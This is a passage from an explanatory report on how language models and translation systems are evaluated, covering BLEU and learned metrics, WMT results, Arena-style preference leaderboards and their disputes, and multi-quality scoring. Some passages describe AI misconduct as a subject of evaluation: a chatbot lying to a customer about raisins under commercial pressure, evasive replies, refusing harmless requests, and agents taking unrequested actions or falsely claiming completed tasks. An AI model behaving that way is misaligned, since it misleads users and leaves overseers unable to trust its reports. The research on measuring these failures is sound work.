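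The metric chrF compares sequences of up to six characters instead of whole words. It combines precision and recall, with more weight on recall. If an output has "operate" where the reference has "operation", BLEU gives no credit for that word, but chrF gives partial credit for the character sequences they share. This is particularly useful in languages where words have many endings.

BERTScore and YiSi-1 use a language model to turn each word into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning in context, and then match words whose numbers are similar, so they can give credit for "surgery" where the reference has "operation". COMET is a metric trained partly on human ratings from earlier WMT competitions. It uses the original text, the translation and the reference. COMETKiwi is a version that doesn't use the reference.

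In 2022, the organisers of WMT's metrics competition endorsed learned metrics in the subtitle of their results, "Stop Using BLEU – Neural Metrics Are Better and More Robust". The 2023 and 2024 results again favoured learned metrics.

### The surprising results of 2025

The 2025 competition had a different result. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman et al., 2025) reports tests of dozens of automatic evaluators on 16 language pairs, with the output of around 20 translation systems for each. Professional translators wrote references from scratch for 14 of the pairs. For most pairs, human annotators marked the errors in a translation and then scored it from 0 to 100.

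At system level, the main measure took every pair of systems and checked whether the evaluator and the annotators agreed on which was better, allowing for how certain the difference was. At segment level, it took pairs of translations of the same passage and counted how often the evaluator put them in the same order as the annotator, with allowance for ties. These are some of the averages for the 14 pairs with references:

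| Evaluator | What it uses | System level | Segment level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | General language model, no reference | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| TASER-Ref | Reasoning model with the reference | 0.846 | 0.549 |
| Claude 4 | General language model, no reference | 0.833 | 0.352 |
| YiSi-1 | Similarity of meaning to the reference | 0.791 | 0.558 |
| chrF | Shared characters | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| BERTScore | Similarity of meaning to the reference | 0.770 | 0.553 |
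| BLEU | Shared words | 0.770 | 0.543 |
| MetricX-25 | Learned metric | 0.711 | 0.530 |
| COMET-22 | Learned metric with the reference | 0.709 | 0.539 |
| Sentinel-cand | Learned metric that sees only the translation | 0.572 | 0.494 |

Large language models were best at ranking whole systems, but YiSi-1, chrF and BERTScore were best at ranking translations of a single passage. The organisers grouped evaluators whose results were too close to separate, and BLEU was in the sixth group for both kinds of ranking, ahead of COMET-22 in each. This was three years after the advice to abandon BLEU in favour of metrics like COMET.

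The segment-level result needs some caution. Only 0.019 separates YiSi-1 from COMET-22. Sentinel-cand, which is deliberately given neither the original text nor the reference, still did slightly better than GPT-4.1. The organisers gave the general language models one standard prompt and no examples, so their scores don't show the best such models could do. TASER-Ref, built on OpenAI's o3, came close to the leaders on passages and had the best average across both levels.

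Lavie and colleagues called the result surprising and could not fully explain it. They pointed out that the texts were harder than in earlier years, each segment was a passage instead of a sentence, and the languages were more varied. They also tested two possible explanations at system level. Replacing their measure with a simple count of agreements made almost no difference. BLEU picked the same winner as the annotators for about 77% of pairs of systems, and GPT-4.1 did so for 85%.

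For the other test, the organisers kept only translation systems that were unlikely to have been tuned for learned metrics such as COMET, a practice that is now common. COMET-22 then rose from 0.709 to 0.770, while BLEU stayed at 0.769. BLEU's lead over COMET at system level therefore seems to have come mostly from Goodhart's law, in that tuning for COMET had made it a less reliable measure. Developers were tuning for BLEU in 2005, and by 2025 it had become more trustworthy partly because they had moved on to other targets. The test did not cover the segment level, where the good results for overlap metrics remain unexplained.

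### When the reference is worse than the output

The rationale for BLEU depends on the human text being better than the machine output, which was a safe assumption in 2002. In the 2025 competition, annotators also scored the professional translators' references, without treating them as the standard. The reference was the clear winner in five language pairs, but it ranked about tenth of 19 from English to Russian and about twelfth of 19 from English to Chinese. In such cases, a system can lose BLEU points by translating better than the reference.

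Lavie and colleagues compared language pairs that had the best references with those that had the worst. BLEU's system-level agreement with annotators was 0.151 lower in the second group, and chrF and YiSi-1 fell by similar amounts. GPT-4.1, which did not use the references, fell by only 0.030, and several other language models did better. The comparison involved only eight language pairs, which also differed in other ways, but a bad reference is likely to affect overlap metrics most.

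BLEU also did badly at picking out disastrous translations, which the organisers defined as those with a human score below 10. Some systems had translated into the wrong dialect or script, for example writing Serbian in Latin letters when the task required Cyrillic. The organisers scored each evaluator by F1, a percentage that is high only if the evaluator catches most of the bad translations and raises few false alarms. For English to Serbian, a second human annotator scored 86%, Claude 4 73%, and BLEU 18%.

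Researchers have often treated a gain of half a BLEU point (on the scale of 100) as an improvement. Lavie and colleagues estimated that two systems must differ by about 0.87 points for an 80% chance that the BLEU difference is statistically significant. The gap must be about 3 points for an 80% chance that human scores also differ significantly and agree with BLEU. They warn against using these figures in place of proper tests.

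### Where learned metrics fail

Other teams contributed "challenge sets", collections of translations designed to expose weaknesses in evaluators. One called CoDrift contains translations that begin faithfully and then drift into fluent but irrelevant text. COMETKiwi and MetricX often gave these translations high scores. An overlap metric is less prone to this error, since irrelevant words seldom match the reference.

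GAMBIT+ tests for gender bias with source sentences that mention an occupation without indicating the person's gender. Each sentence has a masculine and a feminine translation that should get the same score. Every evaluator in the analysis showed a statistically significant difference between the two scores. The average gap was under 4% for some evaluators and over 70% for one based on COMET. Most evaluators scored the masculine versions higher overall, but often scored the feminine ones higher for jobs such as nursing and cleaning.

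Another set covers 11 language pairs involving African languages, with nearly 13,000 human ratings of adequacy. Most evaluators' scores had correlations below 0.4 with these ratings, and the correlation was around 0.1 for Portuguese to Emakhuwa, a language of Mozambique. chrF, which counts matching character sequences, did about as well as MetricX-25, a learned metric built on a 12-billion-parameter model. Learned metrics have little advantage in languages for which they were trained on few human ratings.

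A metric can show low agreement with annotators because the annotators disagree with one another. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) compared people and language models as annotators of detailed translation errors. Agreement was low and varied considerably between languages, subjects and methods of annotation. On some tasks, the models agreed with people as closely as people agreed with each other.

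### The 2026 competition

Large language models led at both levels in the 2026 competition, whose results came out in October. *Hy-MT3* reproduces part of the organisers' table, which covers eight language directions:

| Evaluator | System level | Segment level |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.924 | 0.736 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.920 | 0.735 |
| chrF | 0.890 | 0.601 |
| spBLEU | 0.885 | 0.566 |
| COMET-22 | 0.862 | 0.610 |
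| BERTScore | 0.858 | 0.496 |

This table uses spBLEU, a version of BLEU that counts fragments of words instead of whole words. In 2025 it did slightly better than ordinary BLEU at both levels. The segment-level measure changed between the two years, so only the order of the evaluators is comparable.

Overlap metrics did not keep the lead they had on single passages in 2025. BERTScore, which had been among the top three, fell well behind chrF, COMET-22 and spBLEU. On whole systems, however, chrF and spBLEU still did better than COMET-22 and were only about 0.04 behind the best language models, which is a respectable result for methods that just count matching pieces of text. Tencent has an interest in these comparisons because it was promoting its own evaluator, but the figures here are the organisers' results for other evaluators.

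Neither of the two leading language models used a reference, and references are changing. WMT26 (2026) said that any references in the competition would be machine translations that people had corrected, or texts that a program had selected and reviewed. High overlap with such a reference may partly mean that a system writes like the machine that produced the first draft.

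## The case for asking people which answer they prefer

Researchers trust BLEU and COMET only as far as these metrics agree with human judges. Advocates of preference scores would rather ask the judges directly. They show people two answers to the same question, record which one each person chooses, and combine many such choices into a score for each model.

### From votes to ratings

The simplest human score is an absolute rating. A rater gives each answer a number, say from 1 to 7, and the model's score is the average. Raters can mark an answer as bad even when every other answer is worse. But raters use scales differently, as the wide spread in Tencent's translation scores showed, so the same answer may get a 5 from one person and a 7 from another. Asking raters to choose between two answers avoids this problem because they don't have to use a scale.

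A model's win rate is the share of comparisons that it wins. This is a fair measure if all the models face the same opponents. Otherwise, a model that beats weak chatbots 70% of the time may look better than one that beats the best chatbots half the time. Chess has the same difficulty, and the physicist Arpad Elo devised a rating system to deal with it. Each player has a rating R, and the difference between two ratings predicts the result:

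$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}$$

Players with equal ratings each have a 50% chance of winning. A 100-point lead raises the chance to 64%, and a 200-point lead raises it to 76%. After each game the winner takes points from the loser, more if the win was unexpected. If a game can transfer at most 32 points, a player who is 100 points ahead gains 11.5 by winning and loses 20.5 by losing.

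Elo's method suits chess players because their skill changes over the years. The skill of a language model with fixed parameters doesn't change, but its Elo rating would still depend on the order in which the votes arrived. Leaderboards for language models therefore tend to use the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Its formula is equivalent to Elo's, but it takes all the votes together and finds the ratings that make them most probable. This amounts to minimising log loss on the votes. Log loss is also used to calculate perplexity, where it is measured on words.

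Suppose model A wins 64 of 100 comparisons with B, and B wins 64 of 100 with C. The Bradley-Terry ratings put A 200 points above C and predict that A would win 76% of comparisons with C, even if nobody has compared the two. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) sets out the assumptions behind this prediction. The votes must be an unbiased sample, and a chain of comparisons must connect every pair of models. Preferences must also be transitive, meaning that if people prefer A to B and B to C, they must prefer A to C, because no set of ratings can represent a cycle in which C beats A.

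### What votes can cover

People can judge answers even when there is no single reference answer. A reader can compare two poems, two business plans or two replies to a casual remark and pick the better one.

The person who asked the question also knows better than anyone else what they wanted from the answer. Someone who wants a firm but polite letter to their landlord, for example, can tell whether a draft sounds like them and makes the complaint they had in mind. Perplexity and BLEU don't use this knowledge, because perplexity depends on text that strangers wrote for other purposes and BLEU depends on a translator's wording. If the purpose of a chatbot is to serve its users, their choices are direct evidence of how well it does so.

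Votes can also reflect qualities that no evaluator thought to list. A checklist of grammar, accuracy and tone would not catch that an answer buried its main point in the sixth paragraph or refused a harmless request, but a user annoyed by either fault can vote for the competing answer. However, votes do not record users' reasons, so the resulting rating cannot show whether they preferred an answer for its facts, its tone or its neat layout.

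Live voting also has a practical advantage over fixed tests, whose questions tend to end up in training data. A high score on a fixed test may therefore partly reflect memorization. LMArena (2025), the company behind the best-known preference leaderboard, gave this as its reason for using a continuous stream of new questions. Singh and colleagues criticize that leaderboard but agree that it filled a gap, because multiple-choice tests had failed to reflect the open-ended ways people use these models.

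### InstructGPT

The most influential early evidence for preference training came from InstructGPT, which OpenAI described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). OpenAI started from GPT-3, which it had trained only to continue text. Contractors wrote examples of good answers and ranked alternative outputs, and OpenAI used both to train new versions of GPT-3 in several sizes.

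Raters then compared the models' outputs, mostly on prompts that OpenAI's customers had submitted. They preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When the two models were the same size, raters preferred InstructGPT about 85% of the time. The small model would almost certainly have had a worse perplexity than the large one on ordinary web text.

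The training also made the model more truthful. On *TruthfulQA* (2021), a test whose questions invite common misconceptions, InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. In tasks such as summarising, where an answer should contain only information from the supplied text, it made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. When the prompt asked it to be respectful, it produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. These results suggest that training on preferences doesn't have to make a model less accurate.

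Preferences can't account for all of the improvement, because OpenAI also trained the model on example answers written by contractors. The raters differed from casual users too, since OpenAI had screened them and given them written instructions that covered truthfulness as well as helpfulness.

InstructGPT might have learned only the tastes of the people who supplied its training data. To check this, OpenAI ran a small experiment with raters who had supplied none of that data, and these raters preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as the raters who had.

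InstructGPT still made up facts, gave long, hedging answers to simple questions and sometimes missed false premises in questions. In later results reported in *TruthfulQA*, it scored well above GPT-3 but far below people. A straight-line extrapolation suggested that even an InstructGPT model with 10²⁰ parameters, over 500 million times as many as GPT-3, would score only 48%, compared with 95% for people.

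### How Arena works

In 2023 LMSYS, a research group that began at the University of California, Berkeley, opened Chatbot Arena, a website where anyone could compare chatbots. The site collected about 4,700 valid votes in roughly its first week (LMSYS, *Chatbot Arena*, 2023). It later became LMArena and is now a company called Arena. On 22 November 2026, its text leaderboard listed 427 models, with 9,241,799 votes (Arena, 2026).

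A visitor to Arena types any question and sees answers from two unnamed models side by side. They can continue the conversation with both and, if they wish, vote for the better one or declare a tie. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, which stops people from favouring a famous brand. Arena's *FAQ* explains that votes cast with the names showing don't count towards the rankings.

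In March 2026 Arena began turning a tenth of its ordinary one-model chats into comparisons, and in May it started counting those votes. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) reports that these chats brought in longer and harder questions but also introduced two biases. Voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier replies. Arena added a term for each bias to its Bradley-Terry calculation. It had already begun removing votes from people whose voting patterns looked arbitrary.

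The ratings of the top models are very close. In the November list, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was first with 1,527 points, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 was fifteenth with 1,493. Ignoring ties, the 34-point gap gives the leader a win probability of

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-34/400}} \approx 0.55$$

so voters would be expected to prefer the fifteenth-placed model in about 45% of comparisons. A press release that announces a rise of ten places may be describing a difference that few users would notice.

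Arena also has a financial interest in the developers it ranks, because it sells them evaluations. Constantin (2026) reported in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that this business had reached 100 million dollars in annualised revenue. Arena has published its ranking code, which is a partial safeguard, and has added leaderboards that don't rely on votes alone.

### The French government's arena

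*compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar service of the same name run by the French government. The government opened it in October 2024, mainly because developers had little public data on what French speakers ask and prefer. French made up only 1.5% of the conversations in one well-known LMSYS dataset. By February 2026, the service had collected over 600,000 prompts and 250,000 votes, and about 89% of the prompts were in French. Users don't need an account. After they vote, the site shows the models' names and an estimate of how much energy each answer used.

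Termignon and colleagues report several biases in their data. The voters are volunteers who tend to be interested in AI already, and many come through schools and universities. The site doesn't collect age or occupation, so nobody can reweight the votes to match the population. People on a comparison site may also ask short questions to test the models instead of bringing real tasks. They are reluctant to enter confidential work because the government may publish their prompts, so the data include few prompts about law and healthcare.

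Other biases affect the choice itself. Voters may favour answers that are longer, more confident or full of emojis, even when the information is no better. They can also be influenced too much by an answer's opening words, flattery or a fast response, and some may not read both answers. It can be hard to judge side by side whether an answer is complete, safe or useful in the long run, and a comparison can't show that both answers are poor.

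At first, the open models on the site ran without a system prompt (a developer's standing instructions to a chatbot), while the proprietary ones usually had one. This may have put the open models at a disadvantage.

Termignon and colleagues think the votes are still worth having, and they release them partly so that others can study the biases. They describe their leaderboard as exploratory and educational, while developers usually claim much more for a high rank on Arena's.

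### Style control

Arena's researchers have tried to deal with one of these biases by calculation. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added terms for the style of the answers to the Bradley-Terry model. With length as the only style term, the formula for the probability P that A beats B becomes:

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = \beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma z, \qquad z = \frac{\ell_A-\ell_B}{\ell_A+\ell_B}$$

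The βs are the strengths of the two models, on a scale where one unit equals about 174 rating points. ℓ_A and ℓ_B are the lengths of the answers, and γ is the effect of length, estimated from all the votes. Dividing by the total length makes 20 extra tokens matter much more when the answers have 20 and 40 tokens (|z| = 0.33) than when they have 500 and 520 (|z| = 0.02). The full version has similar terms for headings, bold text and lists.

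Suppose γ is 0.5 and one model's answers are always twice as long as another model's, so that z is 1/3. The formula then gives the model with longer answers a 54% chance of winning even if the two are equally strong. If it wins 54% of the time, style control gives both models the same rating.

Of the features that Li and colleagues tested, length had by far the largest effect. Presentation had evidently influenced the ordinary ranking a good deal. When they controlled for style, two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, fell below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. On difficult prompts, the same control moved Claude 3.5 Sonnet into a tie for first place.

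Style control can also take away credit that a model deserves. An answer that works through a mathematics problem step by step is longer than one that gives only the result, and often better. When longer answers are also better, the calculation may attribute some of their quality to length. Li and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest randomised trials, which could vary the style of answers directly.

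The method also can't correct for anything that it doesn't measure. The two fluent answers about raisins both have seventeen words and no formatting, so style control makes no difference to a vote between the true one and the false one. The warm false answer has thirty words, so in a vote between it and the fluent true answer, the method would attribute some of its appeal to length but none to flattery. Statistical studies of what Arena's voters reward have looked at more such features, and Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a rival leaderboard that also controls for loading time. Adding features still leaves the method dependent on a list, which votes were supposed to make unnecessary.

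Perhaps ratings should not be adjusted for style at all, since someone following a recipe may be better off with a numbered list. A style-controlled rating estimates which model people would prefer if all the answers looked alike, not which model they actually prefer. The right adjustment may also depend on the task. In August 2025 Arena went back to ordinary Bradley-Terry ratings as the default for its search leaderboard, because style had different effects there.

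### Llama 4 Maverick

In early April 2025, Meta's new model Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on the leaderboard. *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* reports that people who tried the model were puzzled because it didn't seem better than several lower-ranked models. Meta had "optimized" the leaderboard version "for conversationality", so it was slightly different from the one Meta had released.

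Within days, Arena said that Meta had misread its policy and "should have made it clearer" that the entry was a custom version tuned for human preference (quoted in Willison, 2025). Arena published more than 2,000 of that version's comparisons, added the released model to the leaderboard and promised to change its rules.

The released model ranked 260th in November 2026. Much of that fall is due to newer models, but some older ones still ranked far higher. The versions of GPT-4.5, ChatGPT-4o and Grok 3 dated February or March 2025 ranked 96th, 101st and 158th. Only one model ranked above Meta's custom version in April 2025, so the custom version must have been ahead of at least two of these three.

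Defenders of preference scores can point out that the votes may have accurately recorded what people thought of the answers they saw. The error was attaching the result to a different model, and a rule that the tested and released versions must be identical can fix that. The effect of tuning is harder to dismiss. Meta optimised a model for human preference, which the leaderboard measures, and that model ranked far higher than the general release.

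### The dispute over private testing

Later that month Singh and colleagues published a broader critique, based on 2 million comparisons and 243 models. They found that some developers tested many unreleased versions on the site under code names and then published only the score of the version they chose. Meta had 27 such versions on the main leaderboard in the month before Llama 4 came out, and Google had 10 in the first three months of 2025. The paper discloses that several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

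Choosing the best of many scores creates a bias even if all the versions are equally good. Every rating includes some luck, and the highest-rated version was probably luckier than the others. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one of Cohere's models to show this. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models in between. Arena objected that the margins of error, around 20 points each way, overlapped, so the difference was noise. That is true, but a developer that can pick the higher score benefits from that noise.

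The two sides disagree about the size of the benefit. Singh and colleagues simulated it, and a summary in their paper gives a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions. The main text gives about 50 points from testing 20, which is hard to reconcile with the first figure. Arena replied that such figures depended on how much variation the simulation assumed between versions, and that the researchers had chosen this amount arbitrarily. Arena estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes.

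Arena's figure is plausible if luck is the only cause. After 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, a rating has a standard error of about 6 points, and the best of 50 identical copies would on average be rated about 14 points too high. An 11-point advantage changes the chance of winning a vote by less than two percentage points, but on the November 2026 leaderboard 11 points separated tenth place from third.

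Arena also argued that new votes after a model's release remove the bias, which is true of the part due to luck. But the versions that developers test usually differ. Singh and colleagues submitted two different versions of a larger Cohere model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. If voters really prefer one version, new votes will confirm its advantage. Arena sees this as a benefit, because the site has helped a developer find its best model. Singh and colleagues see a risk of overfitting, in which developers select for the tastes of Arena's voters and gain little in general quality. Who is right depends on how closely those tastes match what other users need, which can't be determined by collecting more votes on the same site.

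A second complaint was about data. Developers can learn from the questions people put to their models, and Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of those asked on Arena. Arena answered that it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience. It also said that open models accounted for 40.9% of the total, not the 8.8% it attributed to the critics. Most of the disagreement over that share comes from different definitions of "open". The paper's figure of about 9% covers only fully open-source models. The paper counts another 30% separately, for models whose parameters are public but whose training is not, and adding the two gives a total close to Arena's.

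Singh and colleagues tested whether the data helped by training models with different proportions of it. Raising the share from zero to 70% increased the win rate on the ArenaHard test from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena pointed out that ArenaHard consists of 500 fixed questions and uses a language model as the judge, so the experiment involved no human votes. Singh and colleagues note that ArenaHard's results correlate 98.6% with Arena's, but a test can track a leaderboard closely and still exaggerate the effect of training on similar questions.

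"The Leaderboard Illusion" also reports that Arena had quietly stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, though its official list of retired models had only 47. A model removed early has been compared only with the models available at the time, on the questions users were asking then, so its rating is harder to compare with those of later models.

Arena denied giving anyone special treatment. It said that its testing policy had been public since March 2024, that any developer could submit as many versions as Arena's systems could handle, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025 alone. But it did change some rules. It now publishes a list of retired models, and since September 2025 it has marked the score of any model it tested anonymously before release as "preliminary" until enough new votes come in. *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, Arena's current policy,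 requires a developer that wants a score on the leaderboard before the full release to confirm in writing that the tested and released versions are identical, and Arena removes the model if they differ.

Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to go further by publishing the score of every version that a developer submits and setting a public limit on private tests, perhaps three at a time. Arena still allows several private versions and gives the results only to the developer. In May 2025 it promised to release all the votes behind the public leaderboard from that July, but under its current policy, it commits only to sharing portions of its data from time to time.

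## The case for scoring each quality separately

Because votes don't record people's reasons, a chatbot that is careful with facts but dull to read can have the same Arena rating as one that is charming but often wrong. Some researchers conclude that quality has no single scale. They would give a model separate scores for accuracy, honesty, helpfulness and language, so that users can look at the ones that matter for their purpose. Wu and Aji took a similar approach in an experiment that collected several ratings for each answer.

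### Marking translation errors one by one

Translation researchers have a well-established method for scoring each quality separately, called Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). A professional translator reads a translation beside the original and marks every error, noting its severity and its type, such as mistranslation, omission, grammar, terminology or style. A minor error, which readers would notice without being misled, usually adds about 1 penalty point. A major error, which changes or obscures the meaning, usually adds about 5. A system's score is its average penalty per passage, so lower is better.

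MQM would rank the two aspirin translations in the opposite order from BLEU. "The patient should take aspirin before the operation" leaves out "not", a major error, and loses 5 points. "Before surgery the patient must avoid aspirin" has no errors and loses no points, although its BLEU score was only a fifth as high. A developer can also see from the annotation that the error was an omission, but couldn't tell what to fix from a BLEU score of 0.61.

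In *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), Freitag and colleagues applied MQM to the top English-to-German and Chinese-to-English systems from WMT's 2020 competition. Professional translators marked the errors while viewing the whole document. Their ranking of the systems differed substantially from the one WMT had obtained from crowdworkers, and it put human translations clearly ahead of machine ones. Some automatic metrics agreed with the experts better than the crowdworkers did. Because metrics are usually checked against human ratings, a metric could be marked down for disagreeing with crowdworkers who were wrong.

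The experts were more skilled than the crowdworkers and also used a different method, so the change in ranking doesn't prove that marking errors is better than giving an overall score. Marking errors is also slow and expensive. In 2025, most WMT annotators marked errors and then gave an overall score, which kept the benefit of close reading but left each annotator to decide how much the errors mattered.

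### Accuracy tests and honesty tests

Evaluators can check a translation against the original text, but most chatbot answers have no original, so each quality needs its own kind of evidence. To score accuracy, evaluators can compare an answer with the facts. To score honesty, they can compare it with the answer the model gives when the prompt doesn't pressure it to lie, as in MASK.

Suppose a developer's instructions tell a chatbot to promote a company's dog treats, and a customer asks whether raisins are safe for dogs. If the treats contain raisins, the chatbot has a reason to call raisins harmless. If a rival's treats contain them, it has a reason to call them dangerous. An evaluator also asks about raisins in neutral terms, with no product to sell. The possible results are:

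| Neutral answer | Answer to the customer | Is the customer's answer true? | Is it honest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | Dangerous | Yes | Yes |
| Dangerous | Harmless | No | No |
| Harmless | Harmless | No | Yes |
| Harmless | Dangerous | Yes | No |

An accuracy test would give the chatbot in the last row a point, even though it told the customer something it otherwise denies. The test would also give the two false answers the same score, although they need different fixes. Better information would help the model that has the facts wrong, but the model that misled the customer already had the right information.

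A model under pressure can also evade the question. Ren and colleagues counted evasive replies separately from lies, so a model that was explicitly honest in 46% of cases, the best result they reported in early 2025, hadn't necessarily lied in the other 54%. A developer could reduce lying on this test by making a model more evasive, without making it much more useful to the customer.

Later rankings have also separated capability from safety. In late 2025, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* ranked Google's Gemini 3 Pro first on nearly all general capability tests but behind other leading models in safety. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 ranked first in safety and close behind in capability. Safety covers much more than honesty, but a combined score alone would have hidden this difference from buyers.

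*Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) divides conduct much more finely, into 37 behaviours. Its test puts models through adversarial conversations of several turns and grades each behaviour instead of marking it right or wrong. As with any set of tests, separate scores are useful only if they don't all rise and fall together.

### HUMAINE and the ties on trust

Asking people to judge each quality separately seems an obvious improvement on a single vote. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes a large experiment of this kind, called HUMAINE, in which 23,404 people in the United States and Britain, balanced by age, ethnicity and politics, compared 28 models. All three researchers work for Prolific, which recruits paid participants for research and so benefits if developers decide they need representative samples.

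Each participant chose a topic and sent the same messages to two unnamed models at once. The conversation had to last at least three turns. The participant then picked the better model, or declared a tie, overall and on each of four qualities derived from a pilot study: task performance and reasoning, communication style, the flow of the interaction, and "Trust, Ethics & Safety".

People declared a tie in 10% of comparisons when choosing an overall winner, but in 65% when judging trust, ethics and safety. The tie rate for communication style was between 17% and 20% in every age group. For task performance, it was 32% among people aged 18 to 34 and rose to 39% among those aged 55 or over.

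If 90% of comparisons had an overall winner and 65% had a tie on trust, then in at least 55% of comparisons people must have preferred one model overall without seeing any difference in how trustworthy, ethical or safe the two were. An overall preference score built from such choices can't contain much information about trust.

Petrova and colleagues offer two explanations for the ties. The models may have become about equally safe, or the quality may be hard to assess in conversations where people choose the topic. The researchers favor the second explanation, because people seldom raise subjects that would reveal a model's ethics. About 72% of the conversations were requests for information, and the most common subject was health.

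The health conversations suggest a further difficulty. A wrong answer about medicine bears on trust, but the person asking often can't tell that it is wrong. A dog owner who didn't know that raisins are poisonous to dogs, and saw only two fluent answers that contradicted each other, would know that one was false but not which, and could reasonably vote "tie". The true answer would still be far more trustworthy. A tie is therefore weak evidence that two models are equally good, and a developer who reported "no difference in trust" based on such votes would be misleading people.

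Ties don't make a ranking impossible. HUMAINE uses an extended Bradley-Terry model, in which η is the advantage of model A over model B and ν is the tendency to declare ties on a given question:

$$P(\text{A wins}) = \frac{e^{\eta}}{e^{\eta}+e^{-\eta}+\nu}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{\nu}{e^{\eta}+e^{-\eta}+\nu}$$

For two evenly matched models, a 10% tie rate corresponds to a ν of about 0.22 and a 65% tie rate to a ν of about 3.7. If one model, A, has an advantage of 0.5, it wins 67% of comparisons and loses 24% at the lower ν, and wins 28% and loses 10% at the higher ν. A wins about 2.7 times as often as it loses in both cases, so the ranking is the same, but researchers need nearly two and a half times as many comparisons at the higher ν to collect the same number of decisive votes.

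More votes would help only if the decisive ones were about trust. Someone who liked a model might favor it on every quality, which psychologists call a halo effect. The HUMAINE rankings show that this wasn't the only influence on the votes. Mistral's Magistral Medium came second for the flow of its conversation, seventh for task performance and twelfth for trust, ethics and safety. Grok 3, from xAI, came second for task performance and eighth for style. People can evidently separate some qualities, at least on average.

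The trust question itself combines reliability, transparency, ethical conduct and safety, yet raters answer it with one click. A model that stated its uncertainty but gave risky advice might well get a tie because its merits and faults cancelled out. Petrova and colleagues recommend specialised scenarios for these qualities, such as conversations in which users seek high-stakes advice.

### Predicting a choice from its parts

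If quality consists of separate parts, scores for those parts should predict which answer people choose. Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026) tested this in *LFQA-HP-1M*, using answers to questions that need several sentences of explanation. Their dataset contains 1.3 million human choices between two answers. Most come from Reddit and Stack Exchange, where the researchers inferred that people preferred a later comment if it had a higher score than an earlier one.

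They took a sample of 5,074 pairs and scored every answer on nine criteria, using automatic tools. A language model judged coherence, for instance, and a grammar checker counted mistakes. They then fitted a logistic regression, which gives each criterion a weight w and predicts the probability P that people prefer answer A to answer B from the differences between their scores:

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = \sum_k w_k\,(a_k-b_k)$$

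The weights that best fitted people's choices were:

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.59 |
| Completeness | 0.41 |
| Conciseness | 0.17 |
| Use of examples | 0.12 |
| Fluency | 0.09 |
| Factuality | 0.05 |
| Specificity | 0.04 |
| Grammar | −0.04 |
| Relevance | −0.31 |

When two answers differ only by one point in coherence on a scale from 1 to 5, the more coherent answer has a 64% chance of being preferred. When they differ only by one point in factuality, the more factual answer has a 51% chance.

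The formula, a weighted sum of nine scores, picked the preferred answer in 68% of test cases. GPT-4o, which read both answers and judged which one people would prefer, was right in 69%, and giving it definitions of the nine criteria added less than half a percentage point. The formula's accuracy is fairly good evidence that preferences can be broken down into parts, and anyone can see how it reached each prediction. Both methods got almost a third of the choices wrong, perhaps because people care about things that aren't on the list, or because their choices are partly arbitrary. Jahan and colleagues point out that even experts sometimes disagree about the best answer.

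The low weight for factuality in the table doesn't prove that people hardly care whether an answer is true. The factuality scores came from an automatic tool rather than the people choosing between answers, and errors in a measurement tend to push its weight towards zero. Many pairs may also have contained two equally accurate answers. The weight for coherence may even include some of the effect of accuracy, if the language model that scored coherence gave lower scores to answers it detected as false.

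The negative weight for relevance shows that a single weight can be misleading, since taken literally it would mean that people prefer answers that stray from the question. Jahan and colleagues suggest that long-winded answers scored high on relevance but lost the comparison. When criteria overlap, as relevance and completeness surely do, a regression can also give one too much weight and offset this by giving the other too little.

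### Arena looks beyond votes

Arena built its business on a single preference score, but in 2026 it began to add other measures. In June it introduced a leaderboard for agents, which are models that use tools to work through a task, for example by running commands and writing files. Arena assigned models to users' sessions at random and recorded five signals instead of asking users to vote between two answers. Three come from the user: whether they mark the task as a success, whether they praise the work more than they complain, and whether they accept the agent's attempts to fix its mistakes. The other two come from the log of the agent's actions: how quickly it recovers from a failed command and whether it tries to use a tool that doesn't exist. Arena ranked the models on each signal and then averaged the rankings. It revised the signals in November.

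In July Arena added a factuality ranking, which combines votes with checks on the claims in each answer. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) defines factuality as agreement with verifiable information from credible sources on the internet. Arena labelled more than 2 million claims from about 170,000 comparisons. When the ranking started, visitors saw the ordinary leaderboard unless they switched on the factuality ranking.

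The Alignment Index followed on 8 October. Arena (2026) compared 27 models across 90,000 sessions in which people used agents for their own work. According to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), a Chinese technology news report, the index tracks actions the user didn't ask for, statements or facts credited to the wrong source, and false claims to have finished a task. Arena calls these false claims "deceptive completion".

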